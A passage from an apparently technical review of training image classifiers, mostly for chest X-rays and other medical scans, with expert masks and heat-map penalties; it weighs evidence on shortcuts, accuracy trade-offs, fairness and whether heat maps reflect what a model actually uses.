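ALIGN's mask shows which parts of the image help the current classifier, so if the classifier relies on a shortcut such as the metal token, the mask will tend to include it. The limit on the mask's size could also exclude the faint change, because leaving out a weak cue has little effect on the classifier's predictions. ALIGN may help a network ignore clutter that doesn't aid prediction, but it has no information about which predictive cues will fail elsewhere.

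### Training several models and letting experts choose

In the methods so far, someone or something decides what is relevant before or during training. The repeated training that Ross and colleagues used on the digits with grey squares leaves this decision until the end. They call the procedure find-another-explanation:

1. Train a network without guidance.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training images. In each image, mark every gradient that is at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one. This usually marks 2% to 5% of them.
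3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked places.
4. Mark the places the new network uses most, add them to the earlier marks, and train again.
5. Stop when accuracy falls, or when the heat maps stop changing or change only under a much stronger penalty.
6. Show the networks to an expert, who chooses the one with the most sensible reasons.

In the pneumonia example, the first network might rely on the token, the second on cloudiness in the lungs, and the third on the faint change. A doctor could reject the first and keep the other two for further study. Nobody would have to think of the token in advance, and the faint change would at least come to someone's attention.

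The procedure worked as intended on the five-by-five toy images, which have two valid rules. The first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third, barred from both, did no better than guessing. On the table of flowers and tumours, later networks relied less on the flower measurements and did better when they were missing. On the digits, however, some of the networks had started to use the grey squares again by the last round, and on a collection of online messages about religion, test accuracy was unstable from one round to the next.

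A more basic problem is that a network may use several cues at once. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez point out in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) that if the first network uses every cue, the procedure marks them all and ends after one round. They showed how common such mixtures are using data in which any of four rules fitted the labels. Logistic regression was 99% accurate in training, but only 49% to 75% accurate on tests where just one of the rules gave the right answer.

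Their solution is to train the networks together and penalise similarity between them:

L = Σ_m L_m + λ Σ cos²(∇f_a, ∇f_b), over all pairs of networks a and b

L_m is the classification loss of network m, and ∇f is a network's input gradient. If one network responds only to the first cue and another only to the second, their gradients are at right angles and the penalty is zero. If both respond equally to both cues, the squared cosine is 1. On the data with four rules, training with this penalty produced four networks that each followed one rule closely.

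Images are harder, because two networks can satisfy the penalty by using alternate pixels of the same object or by responding strongly to pixels that never change. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez therefore suggest first compressing each image into a few numbers, such as the size and position of a shape, and comparing the networks on those.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a version that uses a few extra labels instead of an expert's judgement of reasons. It trains several classifiers that agree on the original images but differ on unlabelled images from the place where engineers intend to use the model. Someone then labels the images on which the classifiers disagree most, and the engineers keep the classifier that is most accurate on them. For pneumonia, these might be X-rays from a new hospital in which the token suggests one diagnosis and the lungs another. A doctor could label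 those X-rays without knowing that the token caused the disagreement.

### An illustration with three cues

A small invented example shows when each approach would do best. Suppose a model has to tell patients with a disease from an equal number without it, using three independent cues:

- A cue inside the mask, such as cloudiness in the lungs, averages +1 in patients with the disease and −1 in the others.
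- A real cue outside the mask, such as the faint change, averages +0.75 and −0.75.
- A shortcut outside the mask, such as the token, averages +1.5 and −1.5 in the training data.

Each cue also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model multiplies the cues by weights w, adds them up, and predicts the disease if the total is positive. Its accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ(w · m / |w|)

Here m is the list of cue averages for patients with the disease, |w| is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Accuracy is highest when each weight equals its cue's average.

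With the inside cue alone, the ratio is 1 and the accuracy is 84.1%. With both real cues, the ratio is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 and the accuracy is 89.4%. Adding the shortcut raises the ratio to 1.953 and the accuracy to 97.5%. If the shortcut then stops carrying information in use, the model still adds the shortcut's noise to the total. The ratio falls to 1.5625/1.953, or 0.80, and the accuracy falls to 78.8%.

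| Approach | Cues used | As in training | Shortcut vanishes | Shortcut fully reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Inside | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Partial guidance | Inside, real outside | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Unguided | All three | 97.5% | 78.8% | 36% |
| Partial guidance that removes the wrong cue | Inside, shortcut | 96.4% | 71.0% | 24% |

Supporters of the three approaches disagree partly about how much real information lies outside the mask. Here that information adds about five percentage points of accuracy. If the outside cue averaged only 0.25, a model using both real cues would be 84.9% accurate, less than a point better than one using only the mask. There would then be little reason to take any risk for the extra accuracy.

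They also disagree about how badly shortcuts fail. A shortcut may weaken without vanishing once the model is in use. The unguided model beats the mask as long as the shortcut's strength stays above about 0.26, roughly a sixth of its original 1.5, but the unguided model beats partial guidance only above about 0.59. So a hospital that uses a model on its own patients, where little changes, might do best without guidance, while a company that sells the same model to hospitals worldwide would have more reason to remove the shortcut.

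Partial guidance also depends on whether experts can tell the two outside cues apart. If they mistakenly remove the faint change and keep the token, and the token then stops working, accuracy is 71.0%, worse than with no guidance. When the shortcut vanishes, removing one outside cue gives better average accuracy than the mask only if the experts have more than about a 71% chance of removing the right one. If their chance is lower, removing both would be better.

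The example favors partial guidance because it assumes that the cues are independent and that training can remove one completely. In real images, a false cue may be closely tied to a real one, as in the simulations by Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo.

### When nobody knows the false cue

The main weakness of partial guidance is that someone must know which cues are false and usually must describe them in a form a training program can use. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), a study of software that grades spoken English, notes that many methods work only if the shortcut is an explicit input to the model. Engineers can mark a metal token on a chest X-ray, but not the traces of the source hospital spread across most of the image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a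 model to exploit unknown ones.

Removing only some of the shortcuts can also make the model worse for some patients. In Alavi's simplified linear model, each cue adds a fixed amount to the score for the correct class when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it misleads. Suppose the real signal is worth 3 and two shortcuts are worth 4 and 2. If only the larger shortcut misleads, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the prediction is right. Removing the smaller shortcut lowers the total to −1, which makes the prediction wrong.

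Randomising the backgrounds of the bird photographs also lowered accuracy, from 97.3% to 93.5%, on images where only the watermark was misleading. But Alavi proves that in the simplified model, accuracy in the worst group never falls as engineers remove more shortcuts. Removing only the shortcut worth 4 is enough for the real signal to outweigh the remaining one, so the model classifies every group correctly.

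This guarantee assumes that the edits leave the real signal intact. When Alavi deliberately pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the edited images and kept the old label, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In medicine, an editing program would make the equivalent mistake if it smoothed away a sign of disease while removing a token.

Alavi also tried to find the false cues automatically. A program compared images that the network classified incorrectly or with low confidence to images that it classified correctly with high confidence. It turned the differences into hypotheses, such as a reliance on the background, and tested them by editing the images. On the birds with two shortcuts, accuracy in the worst group was 98.0% when the program could choose from a list of exact edits, but 78.9% when it had to generate its own. The program usually identified the right shortcut,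 but across the bird and car photographs, only 14% to 43% of the edits it accepted changed the background to the other type.

Better editing tools could close much of that gap, but they would not remove the need for outside information. Alavi notes that two causal explanations can account for exactly the same training data but imply that different cues will remain reliable.

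## What steering gains and loses in accuracy

Researchers can measure how much a mask both helps and hurts accuracy by training the same network on two versions of a task, one with a shortcut and one without. Viviano and colleagues did this for two diseases on chest X-rays, in work first posted in 2019.

### Two diseases, with and without a shortcut

The first task was to recognise an enlarged heart in films from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the training set, 90% of the films with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, while in the validation and test sets 90% came from the NIH. Every set was split evenly between healthy and sick films and between the two sources, so the healthy films had the opposite split. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the film, where the two sources differed visibly.

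The second task was to recognise pneumonia. The shortcut was the camera view, which was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. One view accounted for 90% of the pneumonia films in training, and the other for 90% in validation and testing. The masks were much tighter than in the first task because they were boxes that radiologists drew around the pneumonia.

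A network that relied only on the hospital would do far worse than guessing on the first test, where 10% of sick films and 90% of healthy films come from PadChest. Given one sick film and one healthy film, the network would rank the sick one higher only if it came from PadChest and the healthy one came from the NIH, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs. Another 18% of pairs would tie. Ties count as half right, so the AUC would be 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

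Viviano and colleagues also built a version of each task in which the disease had no link to the hospital or the view. They trained every method ten times on each version. The table shows the average AUC on the test films.

| Training | Heart, hospital misleads | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, view misleads | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
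| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Second network tries to detect scrambling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

When the hospital was the misleading cue, three methods improved on unguided training by 0.03 to 0.07, recovering less than a third of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The view was a much more damaging shortcut, and reduced the unguided network's score to 0.20. ActDiff raised it to 0.68. GradMask raised it to 0.49, which is a large improvement but no better than chance.

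When the data contained no shortcut, guidance helped little and sometimes made the networks much worse. Three methods lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to between 0.50 and 0.65, while the two gradient penalties lowered it by only 0.01. On the heart films, ActDiff did badly on average, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.20) that some of the networks must have done much better than others.

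### How much of this came from the masks

The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the strength of each penalty. They picked the strength that worked best on the validation films, which had the same link between disease and shortcut as the test films. For GradMask on pneumonia, they ended up with a weight of 6.57 when the view was misleading and 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, when it was not. GradMask therefore did almost no harm in the second case partly because its weight was close to zero.

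The 2017 penalty had the opposite problem, because the search set its weight to only 0.0001 in both tasks with a misleading shortcut. We can therefore learn little from its poor results there about how a strong penalty would perform. Ross and colleagues had mostly used far larger weights, although the two teams may have scaled their losses differently.

Engineers who don't know about a shortcut will usually have validation films that contain it too. Viviano and colleagues repeated the tests with such films, using five runs per method and setting every penalty weight to 1. On the heart films, scrambling still raised the test AUC from 0.64 to 0.78, and GradMask raised it to 0.74. On the pneumonia films, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The unguided network scored 0.37, scrambling reached 0.43, and no other method beat 0.37. The unguided network's AUC on the pneumonia validation films was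 0.92, so validation did not reveal the problem. The researchers recommend tuning on films from a different environment, which can be done without knowing what the shortcut is.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the largest gain in the table. They let the search choose far smaller weights for ActDiff, down to 10⁻¹⁶. With the misleading view, it chose about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly better than with the original weight of 1.6. With no link, it chose about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the AUC was 0.61, still well below the 0.76 of unguided training.

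Viviano and colleagues suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect when the masks are small. But a penalty multiplied by a trillionth should add almost nothing to the loss, so something else probably caused both the gain and the harm. One candidate is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The guided network's rate was nearly 600 times smaller than the unguided network's in the first case and 55 times smaller in the second. The results on the heart films were clearer. With a negligible weight, ActDiff matched unguided training at 0.93 when there was no link, so the harm there was avoidable.

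### Small collections of images

Simpson and colleagues tested GradMask on four tasks with 64 or 128 training scans each and no deliberate shortcut. Averaged over 20 runs, the AUC changed as follows:

- liver: 0.809 to 0.836
- pancreas: 0.776 to 0.783
- heart: 0.864 to 0.877
- brain tumours: 0.826 to 0.798

They conclude that the method reduces overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn accidental details of its training images. Yet the loss on brain tumours is the clearest of the four changes. It is nearly four times its standard error (the uncertainty from averaging over a limited number of runs), compared with less than three times for the liver and just over one for the other two. Simpson and colleagues had also tried up to 512 training scans, and they chose 64 and 128 because improvements first appeared there. That choice favours the method.

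They suggest that shrinking the scans may have erased some small tumours. The masks could also have removed real evidence, since a brain tumour can displace healthy tissue beyond its outline. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Results are equally mixed for extremely small collections. In *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026) trained networks to classify an image by comparing it with one, three or five labelled examples of each class. An added penalty pushed the Grad-CAM map toward the region experts marked. Each task had three classes, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table shows accuracy without guidance, then with it.

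| Examples per class | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Covid X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.2% → 79.0% | 42.2% → 41.8% | 40.8% → 39.4% |
| 3 | 84.7% → 89.2% | 54.3% → 56.5% | 44.6% → 43.0% |
| 5 | 89.2% → 92.1% | 56.2% → 76.1% | 51.0% → 62.1% |

Guidance helped on brain scans at every number of training examples, but on both sets of X-rays it made a large difference only with five examples per class. The 20-point gain on chest X-rays needs confirmation because the paper's figures conflict. With three examples per class and the same penalty weight, accuracy is 73.3% in a chart but 56.5% in the table of best results.

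Better accuracy also does not prove that the experts' regions were responsible. Hundal and colleagues compared their mask penalty with unguided training in 18 settings, combining six networks with three image collections (breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers). Guidance improved accuracy in 16 settings, and the average gain across all 18 was about three percentage points. Accuracy was about as good when they replaced the exact outlines with rough maps from a vision-language model. The exact outlines gave higher accuracy than the rough maps in nine settings, equal accuracy in one and lower accuracy in eight, with an average advantage of about one point.

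The rough maps had low overlap scores because they directed the networks' attention to the wrong places. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having almost any penalty, as with Boyd and colleagues' face images. A fair test of expert knowledge needs to compare expert masks with misplaced masks as well as with no masks.

### Turning up the strength

If guidance restricts a model too much, accuracy should fall as the penalty gets stronger. Wang and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.05 to 1.0, and 0.10 gave the best accuracy on all three collections.

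Faruqui and Dubey looked for the same effect across seven chest conditions, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They trained 224 networks, using eight versions of the loss and four penalty weights from 0.25 to 1.0. As the weight increased, the guided networks' median accuracy stayed about the same, but their mean accuracy fell slightly and their results varied more. So strong guidance made a minority of networks considerably worse without harming the typical one.

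Faruqui and Dubey later trained single networks to recognise 14 abnormalities at once (*Learning from the Right Regions*, 2026). Each abnormality had its own mask, so a network looking for fluid could not avoid the penalty by using the area marked for an enlarged heart. They tried ten penalty weights on each of four network designs, with 12,000 training films and 1,500 test films. The table compares no guidance with the strongest guidance. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that is high when films with an abnormality rank above films without it.

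| Network | Average precision | Share of heat map inside the marks |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.635 → 0.669 | 0.140 → 0.625 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.506 → 0.575 | 0.052 → 0.551 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.539 → 0.535 | 0.060 → 0.403 |
| Swin-B | 0.621 → 0.666 | 0.095 → 0.570 |

Guidance changed the heat maps greatly but accuracy only modestly, mostly for the better. Most of the change in the heat maps came with the weakest guidance, at a weight of 0.1. At that weight, for example, the share inside the marks was already 0.553 for EfficientNet-B1. Stronger penalties added little further agreement with the experts.

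Too much guidance can cause more false alarms. With guidance at full strength, ViT-B/32 found 68.8% of the abnormalities instead of 59.4%, but the share of its positive findings that were correct fell from 67.5% to 56.1%. Part of this change could be chance, since the researchers trained each version only once. The study also could not show whether guidance helps at a new hospital, because all the test films came from the same collection as the training films.

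### New hospitals and groups of patients

In *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained on 627,362 chest X-ray cases from several collections and tested on 134,547 from others. The tasks were to detect lumps in the lungs, fluid around the lungs and fluid within them. During training, a penalty pushed the network's attention toward areas that radiologists had marked. This guidance improved performance on the cases from the other collections in all three tasks, on four measures including AUC.

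They also tested whether the network worked equally well for men and women and for patients of different ages, mainly by measuring the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups. For fluid in the lungs, guidance narrowed the gap between the sexes from 1.14 to 0.17 percentage points and the gap between age groups from 2.91 to 2.01. For lumps, it narrowed the gap between the sexes from 3.50 to 1.07 but widened the gap between age groups from 10.47 to 11.40. For fluid around the lungs, both gaps widened slightly.

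The AUC gap narrowed in three of six comparisons. Across AUC, accuracy, sensitivity and F1 score together, 18 of the 24 gaps in the paper's table narrowed. Luo and colleagues report an improvement in 27 of 30 comparisons, which is more than their table supports. One reviewer pointed out that the paper does not discuss whether the differences are statistically significant, and another described the error bars as fairly large.

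Luo and colleagues varied the share of training data that came with human marks. Fairness improved as the share rose to 75% but worsened at 100%, which they attribute to constraining the network too tightly. This result does not set a safe limit for other tasks, but it agrees with the other evidence that more guidance is not always better.

In another test, Luo and colleagues pushed the network toward random places, which changed in each round of training. Performance fell, and the gaps between groups narrowed. They see this as a trade-off between fairness and performance, but a reviewer of their paper objected that the network had simply become worse for everyone. A network that guesses does equally badly for every group, so it has no gap. A narrower gap is an improvement only if the worst-served group gets better predictions than before.

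Guidance has also helped with unfamiliar data outside medicine. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) reports that attention targets based on physics made networks more robust under distribution shift when locating the tip of a crack in a material. On familiar and mildly unfamiliar data, differences in reliability were mostly not significant, but nearly all the networks did so well there that guidance had little room to help.

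### When the background is useful

Everyday photographs make it easier to see when the area outside a mask helps and when it misleads. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, compared predictions from whole photographs with predictions from a rectangle cropped tightly around the object. They also combined the two. A detection program finds possible objects and rates how much each looks like a distinct object. Their method multiplies this rating by the classifier's confidence and picks the best crop. It then uses the crop's prediction if

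w_crop × p_crop > w_top × p_whole

and the whole photograph's prediction otherwise. Here p is the classifier's confidence, w_crop is the rating of the chosen crop, and w_top is the highest rating of any object in the picture. If the chosen crop has a rating of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7, its score is 0.56. If the top rating is 0.9 and the confidence for the whole picture is 0.6, the score for the whole is 0.54, and the crop wins.

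The table shows the accuracy of one network design, ConvNeXt-Tiny. For the dogs and fungi, the researchers also trained a version of the network on crops. For the other tests, they showed the crop to a network trained on whole photographs.

| Test photographs | Whole photograph | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, a standard collection | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet, where background and object usually go together | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
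| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to cause errors | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Spawrious, dogs whose backgrounds change between training and testing | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| Fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

Cropping greatly improved accuracy when the background was unusual or misleading, but reduced it when the background was informative. On Spawrious, accuracy rose by more than 56 percentage points. This network's losses were smaller, but other networks could lose more. The accuracy of SigLIP2, which matches pictures with text, fell from 74.4% to 57.3% on Hard ImageNet when it saw only the crop. Combining the crop with the full image brought it back to 73.1%.

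The combination works because nobody has to decide in advance whether backgrounds are useful. But it relies on confidence, and a shortcut can make a network very confident. This may be why the combined method did 11 points worse than the crops alone on Spawrious. In medicine, the prediction of a network that had learned to rely on a metal token could override that of a less confident network that used only the lungs.

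The losses from cropping may also overstate how useful the backgrounds were. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on Hard ImageNet mainly to the detection program, which had trouble finding the right object. When they gave the program the correct label to search for, cropping no longer reduced accuracy. This test is easier than real use, where the label is what the classifier has to find, but it shows that a badly placed mask can be mistaken for a loss of useful context.

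With fungi, the researchers suggest that the surroundings help because many species grow only in certain conditions. But when they repeated the comparison with five runs of each network, the average was 43.5% for whole photographs and 44.0% for crops, so the original loss from cropping may have been due to chance. Adding a written record of the habitat raised these figures to 47.3% and 48.2%. Habitat was therefore useful, but the network gained more from receiving it as a separate fact than from seeing the background. Engineers may be able to mask the background and supply its information in another form, but only if they know which cues it contains.

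### Who bears the loss

A lung mask can raise the detection rate for most patients and lower it for a few without changing the average. Suppose 1,000 people have pneumonia. In 900, it causes cloudy patches in the lungs, and in the other 100, it causes only the faint change outside the lungs. An unguided network might detect 765 cases in the first group and 60 in the second, while a network with a lung mask might detect 810 and 15. Both detect 825 cases, but the mask lowers the detection rate in the smaller group from 60% to 15%.

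The patients most at risk are those whose disease least resembles the descriptions on which experts based the mask. Doctors may already miss these patients, as in the knee-pain study, where the standard grade explained little of the extra pain that Black patients reported. Comparing men with women, or older patients with younger ones, may not reveal the harm, because the affected patients may be scattered across all of those groups.

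Guidance can still help when a patient's disease looks unusual. In Wang and colleagues' Covid experiment, it raised the F1 score for the "atypical appearance" class from 54.4% to 93.9%, by far the largest gain of the three classes. Experts had marked the abnormal areas on those films, so the mask included the unusual signs. Guidance also does not necessarily reduce accuracy on rare findings. When Faruqui and Dubey gave all 14 abnormalities equal weight, whether common or rare, guidance at full strength improved the F1 score for three of the four networks.

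The mask's effect on accuracy depends on whether it includes the evidence in a particular patient's image. None of these studies reports accuracy separately for patients whose evidence lies inside the mask and those whose evidence lies outside it. This comparison is difficult because it requires knowing where the evidence is, and nobody knows that for a sign that hasn't been discovered.

### The comparison that would measure the cost directly

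The studies also leave the central question open, because none of them compares the same network trained with and without expert masks on a task where researchers have already confirmed that an unexpected cue is real. The accuracy losses in Viviano and colleagues' experiments could come from losing real cues, poor tuning, or training that became too difficult.

Bowel cancer would be a good test, because several groups of patients now link tumour cells touching fat to worse survival. Pathologists who did not know about this sign, or who followed guidelines written before its discovery, would mark the tissue they considered relevant. Researchers would then train the same network in five ways:

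1. without guidance;
2. with a weak penalty outside the experts' marks;
3. with a strong penalty outside the marks;
4. with the marks widened to include nearby fat;
5. with misplaced marks of the same size, to measure the effect of having any penalty at all.

Each version would need the same number of runs and the same amount of tuning, including of the learning rate. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a deliberate shortcut, for example by having one hospital supply most of the training slides from patients who died. Together, the two experiments would show how much accuracy the experts' marks preserve when a shortcut fails and how much they reduce it when there is no shortcut.

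The test slides should come from both the original hospitals and new ones, and results for patients whose tumours touch fat should be reported separately. If the unguided network predicts survival better for those patients at both the original and new hospitals, the masks have probably removed useful information about the disease. If it does better only at the original hospitals, the extra accuracy probably came from a shortcut. If the masks did remove useful information, results with the widened marks would show whether experts could recover it by drawing a larger boundary.

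## Whether a heat map that looks right means the model is right

Methods that penalise a heat map are based on the assumption that if training moves the bright parts of the map into the mask, the model will base its predictions on what the mask contains. Viviano and colleagues began their chest X-ray experiments with the same assumption. They measured how well their networks' heat maps overlapped the masks, and on real X-rays they found no reliable link between overlap and accuracy.

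### Overlap and accuracy on the same films

For each film, the researchers kept the brightest pixels of the heat map, as many as the mask contained, and computed the overlap score. They did this for input gradients, maps made by covering parts of the image, and integrated gradients, which add up the gradients at many steps between a black image and the real one.

In the artificial task of counting crosses, networks with higher overlap also had a higher AUC, but this pattern did not appear with the X-rays. The table gives three results for pneumonia when the camera view was misleading.

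| Training | AUC | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

ActDiff had the best AUC of all the methods, but its overlap was lower than that of unguided training on all three kinds of map. GradMask had the highest overlap on input-gradient maps, but its networks did no better than guessing. Even that overlap was poor, with a score of 0.17. If the bright area and the mask are the same size and a share s of the bright pixels lies inside the mask, the score is s/(2 − s), so only about 29% of the bright pixels were inside the radiologists' boxes.

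The ActDiff result is weaker evidence than it seems. Its AUC was just as high with almost no penalty, so there was no reason to expect the heat map to shift. GradMask improved both overlap and AUC compared with unguided training. Its result shows that a network can have the best-looking heat map of the group and still classify too poorly to be useful.

On the chest X-rays of enlarged hearts, scrambling the background gave the highest AUC (0.77), even though its overlap was slightly lower than with unguided training (0.38 against 0.40). Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small training sets and severe distribution shifts, so the link between overlap and performance may be stronger elsewhere.

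### How the map and the reasoning come apart

A shortcut can be inside the mask. In the pneumonia films, the camera view changed the average appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. A network could use only the lung pixels, produce a perfect heat map, and still predict pneumonia from the camera view.

A heat map can also look wrong when the model's predictions are right. In a convolutional network, a filter that learns to detect an edge inside the mask also responds to similar edges outside it. Viviano and colleagues suggest this is one reason their guided networks still highlighted places outside the masks. These responses lower the overlap score but don't necessarily make the predictions worse.

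Training can also change what a heat map highlights without changing how well the network performs. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network that detects conditions on chest X-rays, using X-rays that radiologists had marked. They trained one version to make its Grad-CAM map match the marks, and another to make its map match everything outside them.

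| Condition | Further training | AUC | Films with the brightest point inside the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | None | 0.84 | 11% |
| | Toward the marks | 0.84 | 58% |
| | Away from the marks | 0.83 | 3% |
| Widened centre of the chest | None | 0.83 | 36% |
| | Toward the marks | 0.87 | 93% |
| | Away from the marks | 0.87 | 0% |

These figures have two possible explanations, and the AUC is consistent with both. The maps may have stopped reflecting the evidence the network used, or the network may have switched to equally good evidence outside the marks, much as networks could still detect most glaucoma with the optic disc covered.

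Baniecki and colleagues also ran 24 comparisons using three network designs and four other kinds of heat map. Training toward the marks gave a higher AUC than training away from them in 18 of these comparisons, with average AUCs of 0.72 and 0.69. So training a network to look in the wrong place usually lowers its AUC, though often only slightly.

### When random regions work as well

As the experiments with face images suggested, a penalty can raise accuracy whichever regions it favours. The clearest evidence comes from visual question answering, where models answer written questions about pictures, often without using the picture. If the answer to most training questions that begin "What colour" is "white", a model can learn to answer "white" whatever the picture shows. Researchers test for this with the VQA-CPv2 dataset, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between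 training and testing.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by eight to ten percentage points by making models more sensitive to regions that people considered relevant. HINT penalises a model when it ranks the regions differently from people. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions.

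| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of regions made no significant difference. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%, which suggests that the penalties worked by making the models rely less on the common answers. On an ordinary dataset, where those answers remain useful, training with the relevant regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

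Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation with a penalty that uses no regions at all:

L = BCE(P, A) + BCE(P, 0)

P is the list of scores the model gives to all possible answers, and A is the list of correct scores. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures the mismatch between two lists. The second term pushes every score toward zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

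The shortcut here was in the wording of the questions, so no image mask could exclude it, whereas a mask can cover a metal token on a chest X-ray.

### Replies to the random-region result

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that fails when the regions are random. It combines four penalties, which train a model to:

- answer correctly from the relevant regions alone;
- be uncertain when only irrelevant regions remain;
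- have small gradients in irrelevant regions;
- match its heat map to the human marks.

On computer-drawn scenes with shifted answers, the method raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%, while using random regions instead lowered it to 33.3%. On two collections of photographs, the method raised accuracy by two to three points, and random regions again lowered it. Human marks can therefore teach a model something that a general penalty does not.

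The model improved, but its heat maps did not match the human marks more closely. On the computer-drawn scenes, the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.29 without guidance to 0.23 with all four penalties.

Ying and colleagues argue that a heat map's agreement with people is informative only if the map is faithful to the model. They tested faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions a map highlighted and recording how the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful maps, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when the map agreed best with people, but only about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy.

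That result concerns single predictions. The researchers' measures of right reasoning were less useful for choosing between models. Accuracy on familiar questions alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted ones, and adding measures such as stability when irrelevant regions change lowered the correlation to 0.852.

Another reply is that the training data is at fault. Many of these models receive a list of objects found by a detection program instead of the raw picture. If the program misses a cow or mislabels it, guidance directs the model to an object that cannot support the answer. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of the training questions in one collection came with all the information needed to answer them.

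The benefit of the four-part method rose from 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points when the researchers inserted the missing information during training and tested on shifted questions with complete inputs. They found no consistent benefit on a second collection, which has sparser object labels and questions that rely more on common sense. Region supervision therefore seems to require that the marked evidence be present in the model's input, which may not be the case with blurred or shrunken medical scans.

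### Better attention, similar predictions

Exact masks can make heat maps more faithful without making the model much more accurate. Hundal and colleagues blacked out the pixels of each test image, starting with those brightest on the heat map, and measured the area under the model's confidence curve. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly and the area should be small. The area was 39% smaller for networks trained with exact outlines than for those trained with rough maps from a vision-language model. When the researchers started from a black image and restored the pixels in the same order, the area was 35.3% larger for the networks trained with exact outlines, as expected of more faithful maps.

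The two groups had been about equally accurate, so the rough maps may have distorted the networks' heat maps more than their use of the objects. Blacking out pixels also creates images unlike those in training, which can itself lower confidence. Hundal and colleagues conclude that supervision may mainly improve attention, with more modest gains in performance. They also found this with programs that learned to play video games, where masks increased the overlap scores but the improvement in game scores was not statistically significant. More faithful maps could still help a doctor who uses them to check a diagnosis.

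Attention weights can differ even more from what determines a prediction. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found an attention head that attended to text in the corner of chest X-rays, but switching it off had no greater effect on the films where it favoured the corner than on the others. They found similar heads in two other transformers, which favoured the corner in 80% and 88% of the films. Painting realistic texture over the text raised the original head's attention to the lungs by 52% in the films where it had favoured the corner and left it almost unchanged in the others, so the text did influence where the head attended. But in a second X-ray classifier, switching the head off changed only one prediction in 200.

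Further training on X-rays did not remove the behaviour, which persisted in 121 of 123 affected films. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that this training reinforced a shortcut, because the text can indicate the hospital and therefore the likely disease. The increase they cite, from 61.5% to 62.5% of films, amounts to two films. The head already attended to the corner when the network had been trained only on everyday photographs, so this attention is not evidence that the network had learned a medical shortcut.

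They recommend penalising such heads during training, but their own experiments suggest that this could make the attention map much better while barely changing the predictions.

### Changing the image and watching the prediction

Supporters of region supervision can accept these criticisms and ask for better tests. One direct test is to change the evidence in an image and check whether the prediction changes. Reich and Schultz (2024) show why this is necessary in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. On one commonly used test with shifted answers, a model was right 44.6% of the time, but two thirds of its correct answers did not properly depend on the relevant objects.

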